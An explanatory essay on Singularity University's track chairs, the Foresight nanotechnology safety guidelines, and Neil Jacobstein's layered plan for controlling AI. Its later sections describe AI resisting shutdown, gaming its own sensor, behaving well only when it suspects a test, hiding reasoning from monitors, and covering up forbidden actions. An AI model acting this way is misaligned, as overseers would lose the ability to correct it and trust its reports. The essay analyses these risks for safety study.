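# Singularity University's track chairs and what they said about AI

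## The tracks and the people who chaired them

Singularity University is a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches short courses on fast-improving technologies to graduate students, company executives and government officials. It is unaccredited and grants no degrees. Its founders were Peter Diamandis, who had earlier started the X Prize Foundation, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. Some accounts date it to 2008 and others to 2009. The founding meeting took place at NASA's Ames Research Center in September 2008, Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009, and the first students arrived that June.

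The school's name comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil expected computers to reach human intelligence by 2029 and people to be able to upload their minds into machines by 2045, which he called the Singularity. The school mostly did not teach this. In Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009), the reporter expected science-fiction enthusiasts but met students more interested in starting companies, and Wired's *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013) opens by correcting the same expectation. The teachers shared a narrower idea, the "exponential technology".

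### Exponential technologies

High (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Chair At Singularity University On How AI Will Augment Human*, asked Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the teaching on AI and robotics, to describe the university. Jacobstein defined exponential technologies as those that "increase in price performance every eighteen to twenty-four months". Price performance is how much work a dollar buys. He named AI, robotics, synthetic biology (engineering living cells) and nanotechnology, then fields that depend on them, including energy, manufacturing, 3D printing and medicine.

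Jacobstein did not say how large the increase was, but most listeners would assume a doubling, as with computer chips. *A singular vision* (2016), a report by the New Zealand research programme SfTI on a Singularity University summit in Christchurch, gives a faster rate, with speed or power doubling, or cost halving, every year. Over ten years, doubling every 24 months multiplies performance by 32, every 18 months by about 100, and every year by about 1,000. Kurzweil told Popular Science that a mobile phone gave a billion times more computation per dollar than the machines he had shared as a student at MIT. That is about thirty doublings in roughly forty years, or one every sixteen months.

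These are all claims about cost. They are not enough to predict when a car will drive itself safely or when a program will read a scan better than a doctor does, because the price curve does not show how or when cheap computation will lead to a product that works.

### How the courses and tracks worked

The university began with a summer course. In 2009 it chose 40 students from over 1,200 applicants and charged $25,000 for nine weeks, though about two dozen students had scholarships. Diamandis told Pae (2009), in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, that he expected about 120 students a year. Scientific American's *Singularity University*, from the same week, gave 40 for the first class and 120 for the following summer. Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, in a version from a 2013 web archive, gives only 80 students for 2010, out of 1,600 applicants.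 By 2016, Jacobstein told High, the summer class still had about 80 students, many of them winners of national contests, and students could no longer buy a place because Google and other sponsors paid.

According to Popular Science, the summer program had three parts and no tests or papers. Students first attended ten hours of lectures a day on AI, nanotechnology and the other technologies. They then studied particular subjects, which the university called tracks. Finally, they split into four teams, each of which had to devise a project that could start almost immediately and affect a billion people within ten years. In 2009, one team planned a car-sharing service and another planned a machine for printing concrete houses.

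A track was a subject area, and running one was a lighter job than a professor's. Hagel and Brown (2013), in *When the professor works at Google*, reported that each track had a chair and several advisers, all part-time. The chair worked as a curator, using personal contacts to keep up with the field and find new lecturers. Chairs and advisers reviewed each lecture every few months, and on some tracks they replaced up to 85% of the curriculum in a year. The university also hosted 160 guest lecturers a year, 40% of them new. It looked for people who could pass on their expertise and excitement to non-experts, so a chair needed to have good connections and speak well to an audience, as well as know the field.

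Executives got a shorter version. The archived Wikipedia page lists a ten-day course for 40 people at $15,000. The Wired article describes about 80 people paying up to $12,000 each for seven days, and KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singularity University* gives the same price for a class of computer hackers, Defense Department leaders and Fortune 500 executives. By 2016 the course had shrunk to about five days and ran every couple of months for 80 to 100 people. In an early session in 2009, participants spent roughly three days on classroom introductions and another three visiting Silicon Valley companies, according to a Wired report preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *Singularity University*. An executive might therefore hear a chair speak for only an hour or two on a whole field.

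The archived Wikipedia page lists ten tracks:

| Track | Chairs |
|---|---|
| Futures Studies and Forecasting | Ray Kurzweil, Paul Saffo |
| Policy, Law and Ethics | Marc Goodman |
| Entrepreneurship | Eric Ries |
| Networks and Computing Systems | John Gage, Brad Templeton |
| Biotechnology and Bioinformatics | Raymond McCauley |
| Nanotechnology | Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas Jr. |
| Medicine and Neuroscience | Daniel Kraft, Michael McCullough |
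| AI, Robotics, and Cognitive Computing | Neil Jacobstein, Raj Reddy |
| Energy and Ecological Systems | Gregg Maryniak |
| Space and Physical Sciences | Dan Barry |

Volunteers compiled the roster from the university's 2009 track list and an August 2012 article in a local newspaper, so it doesn't cover later changes. By September 2013, Hagel and Brown counted twelve tracks. The roster is still the best source for checking less precise descriptions of who taught what.

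### Six of the teachers

Before joining Singularity University, **Neil Jacobstein** was chief executive of Teknowledge, an early AI company, and before that a graduate research intern at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, according to the Aspen Institute. He has also chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a nanotechnology nonprofit, since 1992. At Singularity University he chaired the AI track with Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. INKtalks' *Neil Jacobstein* dates his term as the university's president from October 2010 to October 2011.

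Sources disagree on whether Jacobstein still chairs the track. Singularity University's speaker page, *Neil Jacobstein*, lists him as the current chair, and someone must have edited it in 2023 or later, since it advertises a talk on "ChatGPT4". The Aspen Institute's biography lists him as a faculty member and former chair. The biography looks more up to date, because it gives 2022 as the end of his visiting post at Stanford, which Singularity University's page still lists as current. Most likely he gave up the chair and went on teaching. The title may also have lost much of its meaning, because Singularity University now describes its teachers as "experts", with a select group of "fellows", and sends them around the world instead of keeping a fixed faculty on campus.

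**Ralph Merkle** was already famous for co-inventing public key cryptography, which lets two people who have never shared a secret exchange private messages. He did that work as a doctoral student at Stanford, where he finished in 1979. According to Coast to Coast AM, a radio programme, he worked on computational nanotechnology at Xerox PARC from 1988 to 1999, then moved to the nanotechnology company Zyvex. The Org's *Ralph C. Merkle* also lists two earlier degrees from Berkeley, the second in computer science. His subject is molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules precisely. In *Ralph C. Merkle*, Merkle gives his current post as senior research fellow at the institute that Jacobstein chairs. Both men worked on nanotechnology safety guidelines before the university was founded.

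The 2013 list puts **Brad Templeton** under networks and computing, with John Gage, and Kinnernet Europe's *Brad Templeton* also says he "was chair for computing". He is sometimes described as the university's robotics specialist because he was an early member of the team behind Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, and because Singularity University's *Singularity Experts* lists robotics first among his subjects. Before joining that team, he founded ClariNet, an internet publishing business that he and his hosts call the world's first dot-com, and he chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The start and end dates of his term as track chair are uncertain.

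**Vivek Wadhwa**, vice president for academics and innovation by February 2012, oversaw all the academic programmes but did not chair a track. SVOD's speaker biography, *Vivek Wadhwa*, lists a computing degree from the University of Canberra and an MBA from New York University. At the investment bank CS First Boston, he led the development of tools for writing software, which the bank spun off as Seer Technologies, with Wadhwa as chief technology officer. He later founded Relativity Technologies, took research posts at Duke and Stanford, and wrote a regular column for *The Washington Post*.

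**Daniel Kraft** is the physician of the group. Stanford University's *Daniel Kraft, MD* lists a Stanford medical degree, a Harvard residency in internal medicine and pediatrics, and Stanford fellowships in blood disorders, cancer and bone marrow transplantation. He has chaired medicine since the university's inception in 2008, according to the interview series CXOTalk, though teaching did not begin until the next summer. He also founded the conference Exponential Medicine, now NextMed Health. A second Aspen Institute biography still lists him as faculty chair for medicine and neuroscience, a track he shared with Michael McCullough in the 2013 list.

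**Andrew Hessel** is the hardest to place, because the 2013 list names only Raymond McCauley for biotechnology, while other sources describe Hessel as a co-chair. Dingle (2011), an interview with him for the South African site ITWeb, introduced him as co-chair of the biotechnology and bioinformatics track. Stanford Medicine, announcing a talk of his in May 2015, said he had held the post since 2009. The Berggruen Institute's *Andrew Hessel* also lists him on the faculty from 2009, and *Andrew Hessel* from Mindstate Design, a company he advises, describes him as a former co-chair. He probably held the post from 2009 until at least 2015, which would mean the 2013 list is incomplete. Hessel works in synthetic biology. He was a researcher at the software company Autodesk from 2012 to 2017 and now runs Humane Genomics, which develops virus-based cancer therapies, starting with treatments for dogs.

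### What kind of record they left

These six people made most of their statements about AI in lectures, conference talks and interviews. The exceptions are Wadhwa's columns and the nanotechnology guidelines. Talks aren't footnoted or peer-reviewed. Speakers round their numbers and leave out conditions, and whoever writes up the talk then keeps the quotable parts.

The person reporting a chair's words often worked for the university. Singularity University (2012) announced in November of that year that it had bought Singularity Hub, a technology news site. Rob Nail, the chief executive, called the site "our media platform", and Diamandis recommended it as a source of positive news because he thought the press too negative. Keith Kleiner, the site's founder, promised to keep its coverage balanced and critical, but he also became a vice president of the university. The following month Singularity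 University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, one of the main annual conferences on AI. Singularity Hub had good reason to report the university's faculty correctly, so its articles are decent evidence of what a chair said, but poor evidence of how well the claim stood up to questions. Similar caution applies to the technology site New Atlas, whose reporter attended as the university's guest, and to the biographies above, since speakers usually supply their own.

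A Popular Science reporter sat in on a workshop in which Melanie Swan, a hedge-fund manager on the faculty, predicted a full simulation of the human brain by 2018. The students nodded and went on typing. No one had produced such a simulation by the end of that year.

That article also contains the clearest complaint by an established publication that the school was promotional. The reporter concluded that the link with Kurzweil was "primarily a marketing tool to attract attention and top faculty", and found the final presentations as much a pitch to the venture capitalists in the room as an end-of-term exercise. But he also thought the students were serious and practical, and he watched audience members ask the house-printing team hard questions. Bob Richards, who had helped Diamandis plan the school, told the reporter that the founders had expected to be accused of running a "Church of Ray"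 and that the university was an academic institution, not a religion.

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, a talk to a local meetup that the university itself had organised in the Netherlands, the blogger Socrates (2015) argued that the school was neither about the singularity nor a university. Nail phoned him within two days and said that some of his points were good and some bad, without saying which.

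By then a for-profit company, Singularity Education Group, had replaced the nonprofit. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in February 2018 that Google had ended a grant of $1.5 million a year and that faculty members were frustrated by the company's focus on profit. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) replied that many of the accusations concerned the predecessor organisation. He wrote that Google had reduced its support for the summer programme because the university was rebuilding it, and that Google was still paying for other work. He attributed the loss of 14 jobs to the same rebuilding but did not answer the complaint about profit.

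## Merkle, Jacobstein and the nanotechnology safety guidelines

Ralph Merkle and Neil Jacobstein, who later became track chairs at Singularity University, helped write safety rules for nanotechnology machines that nobody had yet built. They were among twelve people who met in Monterey, California, from 19 to 21 February 1999, ten years before the university taught its first class. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which Jacobstein chaired, sponsored the meeting with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded in 1986. Merkle (2015) recalled in a conference talk, *Science, Technology, and Exaltation*, that the retreat took place at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering.

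Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* had proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. Khushf (2004) explained in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* that the worst fear about them was "gray goo", in which assemblers copy themselves without limit and use up all living matter as raw material.

The group agreed on a draft and spent the rest of 1999 reviewing it. They were still debating whether to publish it when *Wired* ran "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. The article, by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the same fear to a wide audience and argued for giving up such technologies altogether. In May, Jacobstein led a workshop session on the draft and invited Joy, who suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. Insurers that must pay for accidents have a reason to inspect their customers and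 charge careless ones more.

Version 3.7, the first to be made public, was published by the Foresight Institute that June and weakened the idea. It proposed insurance discounts for developers who certified that they followed the Guidelines, and listed compulsory insurance only as one possible way to enforce later versions. Jacobstein rewrote the document as a set of scorecards in 2004 and produced version 6 in April 2006.

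### The safeguards

Version 6 of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a machine that carries both the equipment to build a copy of itself and the instructions for doing so, along with the means to read them.

The first safeguard is not to build a self-replicating machine. Jacobstein pointed to a factory design that Merkle had published in 1997, in which small machines join nanoscale blocks into parts and larger machines join those parts, until the products reach ordinary size. A machine taken out of such a factory would be as harmless as a light bulb out of its socket. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued in 2004 that manufacturing never needs general-purpose replicators. If they were right, the safe design is also simpler and cheaper, so an honest manufacturer loses nothing by choosing it, but this does not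 protect against someone who wants a replicator as a weapon.

Jacobstein thought that some machines for medicine, environmental monitoring or security might still need to replicate under supervision. For these he described a "broadcast architecture", in which the machine stores no instructions and instead receives them, encrypted, from an external transmitter. If the signal is cut, the machine stops copying itself. However, anyone who captures the transmitter or steals the keys can command every machine that receives its signal.

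A "vitamin architecture" makes a machine depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature. A machine that escaped would run out of it and stop. An attacker could still supply the substance in a laboratory, but the machines could not spread through the countryside without it.

Version 3.7 had more safeguards of this kind, including expiry dates and control signals routed so that no part of a machine works alone. It also aimed to prevent replicators from evolving. A living cell often survives a copying error, which allows natural selection to act on the change. The Guidelines called for a replicator to store its own blueprint in encrypted form, so that a single copying error would scramble the whole blueprint and the faulty copy could build nothing.

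Merkle and Robert Freitas, later his co-chair at the university, examined the possible designs more systematically in a 2004 book, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which lists 137 properties in which replicators can differ, such as what a machine takes in, what it puts out, and what share of its own parts it can make, repair or power. Jacobstein treated each property as a possible control point, where a designer could add a safety feature or an off switch. The 137 properties are design choices, and nobody had shown that a safeguard for each would work. Freitas and Merkle ruled out replicators that can survive mutation or evolve, and replicators that compete with living things or use them as raw material.

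Jacobstein wanted several controls in every machine, an idea he later applied to AI. Having several controls protects well against accidents if their failures are unrelated. If each of three controls fails once in a thousand times, all three fail together once in a billion times. But an attacker can disable the controls one after another, and then the failures are related.

Jacobstein proposed a defense against attackers: an "immune system" of supervised machines that would watch the environment and respond to hostile replicators. He admitted that a skilled opponent might turn it against its owners, as in autoimmune disease, and that attackers and defenders might keep adapting to each other like predators and prey.

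The scorecards turned all this into a checklist. In version 4, which the Foresight Institute published in 2004, users gave themselves 0 to 5 points on each item. Professionals and companies could each score up to 40 points, and governments up to 55. Jacobstein had noticed that self-assessment was becoming standard in industrial quality programmes. But no outsider checked the scores, and every item counted the same, so a company could score 35 out of 40 even if its replicators were able to evolve.

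### The argument against a ban

In response to calls for a ban, the Guidelines argued that a ban could avoid the risks if it were 100% effective, but that one that was 99.99% effective could leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Jacobstein supported this argument with the example of the treaty against biological weapons, which countries had violated on a massive scale from the start. Controls on nuclear weapons had worked better, but bomb makers need scarce materials, while molecular manufacturing could use carbon. He also expected countries that obeyed a strict treaty to fall behind those that did not.

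Version 3.7 of the guidelines states that a 99.99% effective ban "would" leave the field to evaders, and versions from 4 on change this to "could". The softer wording is more accurate, because the danger depends less on the percentage than on whether the evaders can finish the work without the suppliers, trained chemists and published research that a ban would take away. Merkle guessed in 2015 that the whole project would cost about a billion dollars, and warned that spending a lot without focus could produce nothing. Many governments could manage such a project, but few terrorist groups could. The argument against a ban is therefore strong if a large state secretly breaks it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons, and much weaker if the only evaders are small groups.

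Voluntary guidelines have the same problem, since far more than 0.01% of developers might ignore them. Jacobstein answered that responsible developers would meanwhile be building monitoring and countermeasures. That works only if defence can keep up with attack. At a Stanford debate on 1 April 2000, Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive. According to Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an audience member's account, Merkle dodged the question. In the same writer's paraphrase, he mainly argued that someone with a worse view of the world might get there first.

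### Norms, law and the DNA precedent

The Guidelines relied on professional norms, or "soft law", and made stronger claims for them over time. The 2004 version states that soft law "may be, in some instances" as effective as legislation, while the 2006 version states that it is "at least as effective". Both cite the same precedent, the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice together genes from different organisms. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their plans for review although they did not have to.

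That is evidence that norms can spread beyond the people they bind. But the NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, so the case does not cleanly test norms against law. Biologists had also begun with a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments in 1974, which is closer to what Joy wanted than to what the Guidelines proposed. The NIH relaxed its rules over the years as the feared dangers did not appear, so the lack of a disaster does not prove that the rules prevented one.

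Jim Von Ehr, the president of Merkle's employer Zyvex, seems to have wanted more than norms. In the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), he urged funding agencies, even military ones, to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before paying for advanced work. Jacobstein called soft law a first line of defence and accepted that legislation also had a role.

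Jacobstein acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, engineer replicators able to spread in nature. He also admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made the Guidelines hard for the field to accept.

There were few developers to accept the guidelines. Khushf counted only one company, Zyvex, whose stated goal was to build assemblers. Most nanotechnology researchers worked on other things, and many regarded Drexler's machines as science fiction. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, accused Drexler of living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

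Merkle's advice changed between 2000 and 2015. In 2000 he said the safest approach was public oversight and discussion in democratic countries, partly because it would pre-empt secret work by undemocratic regimes. In 2015, when an audience member asked him how to reduce the risks, he recommended a low-profile project with responsible backers who would sell the products and keep the method secret. He did not explain the change. He said the point was moot for the moment because nobody was running such a project.

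Merkle blamed Joy. He said the US government's nanotechnology programme had set aside money to study whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and that officials dropped the study after Joy's article because they feared a backlash. If he was right, the field went without a serious project for fifteen years and nobody else stepped in to build the machines, although the argument against a ban is that evaders would. Smalley would have given a simpler explanation, that the machines can't be built.

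### Merkle on machine intelligence

Merkle's best-known work on AI is an estimate of how much computing the brain does. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he reasoned that the brain's energy supply limits how many nerve impulses it can send, because every impulse uses energy.

The brain uses about 25 watts, which he rounded down to 10 for useful computation. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each stretch stores electric charge like a capacitor, with a capacitance (C) of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads at a voltage (V) of about 0.11 volts. The energy of one jump is then

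½CV² = ½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

Dividing 10 watts by that figure gives at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

To convert jumps into operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals another. Textbooks did not usually give it, so he worked it out from behaviour. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses at a millisecond each. The signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time, which gives one synapse per millimetre, or one per jump. He compared the result with those of two other methods.

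| Method | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10 watts ÷ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per jump | at most 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Counting synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 impulses a second | 10¹⁶ |
| Scaling up from the retina | 10¹⁰ additions a second × 100 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |

Merkle settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. The methods measure slightly different things, since an addition in the retina involves more computation than one synapse firing. The estimate of synapse spacing is probably the weakest step, because it comes from a single rough observation.

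He concluded that hardware would soon overtake the brain and that software remained the major challenge. With mature nanotechnology, he expected a desktop computer to match a billion to a trillion people.

Forecasters still use the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI needs, and some of them start from its energy use. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), staff at the research funder Open Philanthropy asked the physicist about Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 10 watts would allow more than 10²¹ erasures a second, over a million times Merkle's limit. Merkle got a much tighter figure by using the energy that real nerve impulses consume. *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also compared the brain's energy use with that of computer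 chips, and argued that AI was held back by a lack of knowledge of the right algorithms. Merkle had expressed much the same reservation about software in 1989.

Merkle said little about the risks of AI. His clearest statement is a June 1989 post to an internet discussion group, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (Merkle, 1989). He was "not impressed" by the fear that an intelligent machine would turn on its makers like Frankenstein's monster. He worried instead about misuse, since the machine would do more or less what its builders designed it to do, over a million times faster than a person, and "we" might not like the people setting its tasks.

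Merkle gave no reason for dismissing the other danger, and part of the same post counts against doing so. He suggested that engineers could copy the brain piece by piece and connect the pieces without understanding how the whole worked. Engineers who don't understand their machine are in a poor position to promise that it will do what they designed it to do.

Merkle came closer to that problem in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), which proposed government by software. He listed the arrival of AI among the reasons for better government, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In his scheme, citizens would rate each year from 0 to 1, and a betting market would choose the policies that traders expected to raise future ratings. His "nightmare scenario" was a system that pursued the goal its designers had given it by stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains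 so that they always voted 1.

Merkle also noticed that the market price would not reflect a 20% chance of a policy ending the world, because nobody could collect on the bet. For such cases he proposed an anonymous vote by a committee of experts. He asked whether self-improving organisations that disregarded human welfare would outcompete his democratic ones. He thought the democratic ones would probably win because more people would support them.

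## Neil Jacobstein on the risks of AI and how to control them

Neil Jacobstein, unlike Merkle, set out a plan for controlling AI, in a series of public statements from 2014 to 2016. At Singularity University's Summit Europe in 2014, he said that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, was out of reach for the time being. But he considered malevolence a realistic danger and wanted developers to test AI in a "sand box", a sealed computing environment that keeps a program from doing harm outside it. The two views are consistent because people can misuse AI long before it becomes superintelligent.

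In January 2015 Jacobstein attended a conference in Puerto Rico run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. About 80 people came, including Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), they discussed AI's economic effects, how and when people might build human-level AI, whether an "intelligence explosion" could follow, and legal questions. The organisers kept out the press and forbade sharing anyone's remarks without permission, so there is no public record of what Jacobstein said. The institute's list of participants, *The Future of AI*, gives his research subject as "augmented decision systems", software that helps people make decisions. Working on AI that assists people may have contributed to his optimism.

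The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Jacobstein signed. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it on 11 January. The signatories asked for more research on making AI do "what we want", but not for a pause or new laws. They included Yann LeCun, who dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that outcome. Jacobstein's signature therefore shows that he thought the research worthwhile, but not how large he thought the danger was.

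Jacobstein gave his fullest account in New Atlas' *One Big Question*, an interview from a Singularity University summit in Christchurch. IT Brief New Zealand's *SingularityU New Zealand Summit fast approaching* (2016) announced the summit for 14 to 16 November 2016. Jacobstein saw no possibility that people would give up AI because something might go wrong. He wanted developers to work continually on "verification, validity, security and control".

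He has since updated his talks to keep up with the field. *Life as we Know it Meets Artificial Intelligence*, a page from his speaking agency, Leading Authorities, advertises a talk that covers generative AI and reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Another talk treats privacy, bias and accountability as near-term issues and "alignment with potential superintelligences" as a longer-term one. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. Agencies write these descriptions to sell talks, so the descriptions show which problems he discusses but not his answers.

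### Four steps for a robot vacuum cleaner

Jacobstein took his four steps from *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research agenda attached to the letter, though he did not mention it in the interview. The agenda uses the same four words in the same order, with nearly the same definitions. It illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner, which can also illustrate the other steps.

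Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Engineers try to prove that if the surroundings meet assumptions φ, the system's behaviour meets requirements ψ. If the specification tells the robot to collect as much dirt as possible, φ might be that the dirt sensor works, and ψ that the robot always chooses the action that collects the most dirt.

Validity is whether a system that meets its specification also behaves acceptably. This robot doesn't behave acceptably, because it can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. If it does this ten times with 100 grams of dirt, it scores 1,000 grams and the floor is no cleaner. The engineers should have rewarded a clean floor, although a robot that judges the floor with its own camera might then push the dirt under the sofa. Russell and colleagues warned that a correct specification can be harder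 to write than correct code. Nobody can prove that a specification captures what people want, because "desirable" has no formal definition. Jacobstein said developers should test for validity, but testers find only the failures they think to look for.

Security protects the robot against tampering. Jacobstein wanted protection from hacking "from within or without". For example, a burglar might break into the robot through the home's wireless network and use its camera to look around, or a capable robot might alter its own dirt sensor so that every floor looked clean. Russell and colleagues proposed research on "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave, and Jacobstein's sandbox is one such container. They suggested designing each system and its container together if containing AI in general proved too hard.

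Control is the ability to interrupt and correct a system that has gone wrong. If one of today's robot vacuum cleaners starts sucking up the curtains, its owner can easily switch it off. But a much more capable robot whose goal was a clean floor would have a reason to stop its owner from reaching the switch, because the floor gets dirty while the robot is off. Researchers call a system that does not resist correction "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues thought that work on building such systems looked tractable. Control is meant to catch whatever the other steps miss, but it gets harder as the AI gets more capable.

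Verification has its own limits. Programmers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, but an AI works in surroundings that its designers only partly know, and it often learns its behaviour from data. Russell and colleagues noted that statistical guarantees for learning systems need impractically large samples even in simple settings. An AI that rewrites itself also faces a logical obstacle. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable.

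AI is now making some of this work easier. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research on how language models make it feasible to formally verify software on a much larger scale. Formal verification could help secure the ordinary code around an AI, including its sandbox. It is much less useful for checking a chatbot's behavior, because nobody has a complete specification of how a chatbot should behave.

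### What he carried over from nanotechnology

Jacobstein's other main ideas about controlling AI came from his own nanotechnology guidelines.

| Idea | Nanotechnology guidelines, 2006 | AI interview, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Rogue replicators are like internet viruses, and the defences are like anti-virus programs | Viruses and worms are "snippets of AI", and other AI detects them |
| Predator and prey | Attackers and defenders keep responding to each other's latest methods | Malware and defences both keep getting more sophisticated |
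| Layers | "Layers of redundant embedded controls" | "Perhaps a dozen" layered, redundant control systems |
| Responsibility | Drivers answer for how they use cars and have to carry insurance | Owners and users answer for what their AI does |
| Regulation | "Thoughtful regulation" alongside industry's own controls | "Thoughtful, considered regulation", but not as a first or second choice |

Jacobstein called malware "good news" because people have been running this experiment for a long time, but the experiment is less reassuring than he suggested. Most viruses are fixed programs that copy themselves and do not learn or plan. Anti-virus companies usually learn about a new virus after it has infected somebody, and then send everyone else an update. Predators and prey can coexist forever only because neither wipes out the other. If a single failure of an AI could be catastrophic, people might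 not survive to respond to it.

The best reply is that small failures will probably come before large ones, and developers can learn from them. But developers can't learn from failures that a system hides, and a sudden jump in ability could make the first serious failure a very large one.

### A dozen layers of control

Jacobstein did not explain why he chose a dozen layers or how often he expected one to fail. Hypothetically, if each layer failed in 10% of dangerous cases, independently of the others, all twelve would fail together in one dangerous case in a trillion (0.1¹²).

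Now suppose the layers share a weakness that defeats all of them in 1% of cases. They might run on the same computer network, for example, or have the same administrator. With *n* layers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 12 | one in a trillion | 1.0% |

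The shared weakness makes total failure ten billion times more likely. It also makes the last nine layers nearly useless, since they reduce the risk only from 1.1% to 1.0%. A developer with three layers should therefore look for what those layers have in common before adding a fourth.

Jacobstein never claimed that his layers would be independent, and he could answer that good engineers would choose different kinds of control. A physical power switch, a monitor built by another company and a limit on network access are unlikely to share a software bug. That is a good answer, but it means the variety of the layers matters more than their number.

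Several of Jacobstein's safeguards depend on people being able to find out what an AI is doing or will do, and by late 2026 researchers had evidence that this dependence could be a weakness shared by many layers of protection. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside AI models, had long aimed to understand their mechanisms completely but now gives priority to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Without a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, engineers have little basis for proving how it will behave.

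Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey warned that this may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at unwritten reasoning than its earlier models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also wrote that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the hacking "from within" that Jacobstein mentioned has now happened.

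Models also sometimes suspect they are being tested, a problem Anthropic had already studied in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can pass any number of tests it recognises, including those in a sandbox.

Anthropic has responded by building monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The monitors are still useful to a scheme like Jacobstein's because they can work when what a model says is misleading.

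### People, morals and rules

Jacobstein was also optimistic because far more people want to build up civilisation than to tear it down, which gives the builders more computing power and better algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the warning in his guidelines about the few who would evade a ban, because if so few people can do serious harm, being outnumbered will not stop them.

Jacobstein answers in the guidelines that responsible developers would be building defences. This answer is fair where one company's update protects millions of computers, but weaker where an attacker has to succeed only once. It also does not cover accidents, which he said could happen "with the best of intentions".

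Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 with a promise to share its research. Jacobstein also expected it to do more good than harm, but saw a risk in distributing powerful AI all over the world. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) raised the same worry that December, beginning with a 1914 H.G. Wells novel in which a man can carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. OpenAI later kept its strongest models closed, so the risk now comes more from other developers who publish theirs.

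Jacobstein also weighed AI against dangers people have got used to, such as nuclear war, climate change, hunger and pandemics. He argued that technology could reduce these and make a good outcome more likely in 2035 or 2045. A sceptic could answer that much of this work needs only specialised AI, which developers could build without building superintelligence. Jacobstein's best defence is that people die of disease and hunger while better tools are delayed. This is a strong case for useful AI, but it does not show that the most powerful systems are worth their extra risk.

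His most unusual argument was that AIs will learn morality by watching people, as children pick up habits and attitudes from their parents. He was partly right about how AI would develop, since developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on human judgements of their answers. But the writing includes cruelty and fraud as well as kindness, and a model can learn to describe good behaviour without being disposed to behave well. Children also share their parents' biology, including an innate capacity for sympathy.

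Russell and colleagues discussed a more formal version, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. The method has to allow for human weakness, because a system that watches a smoker trying to quit might infer that the smoker wants more cigarettes.

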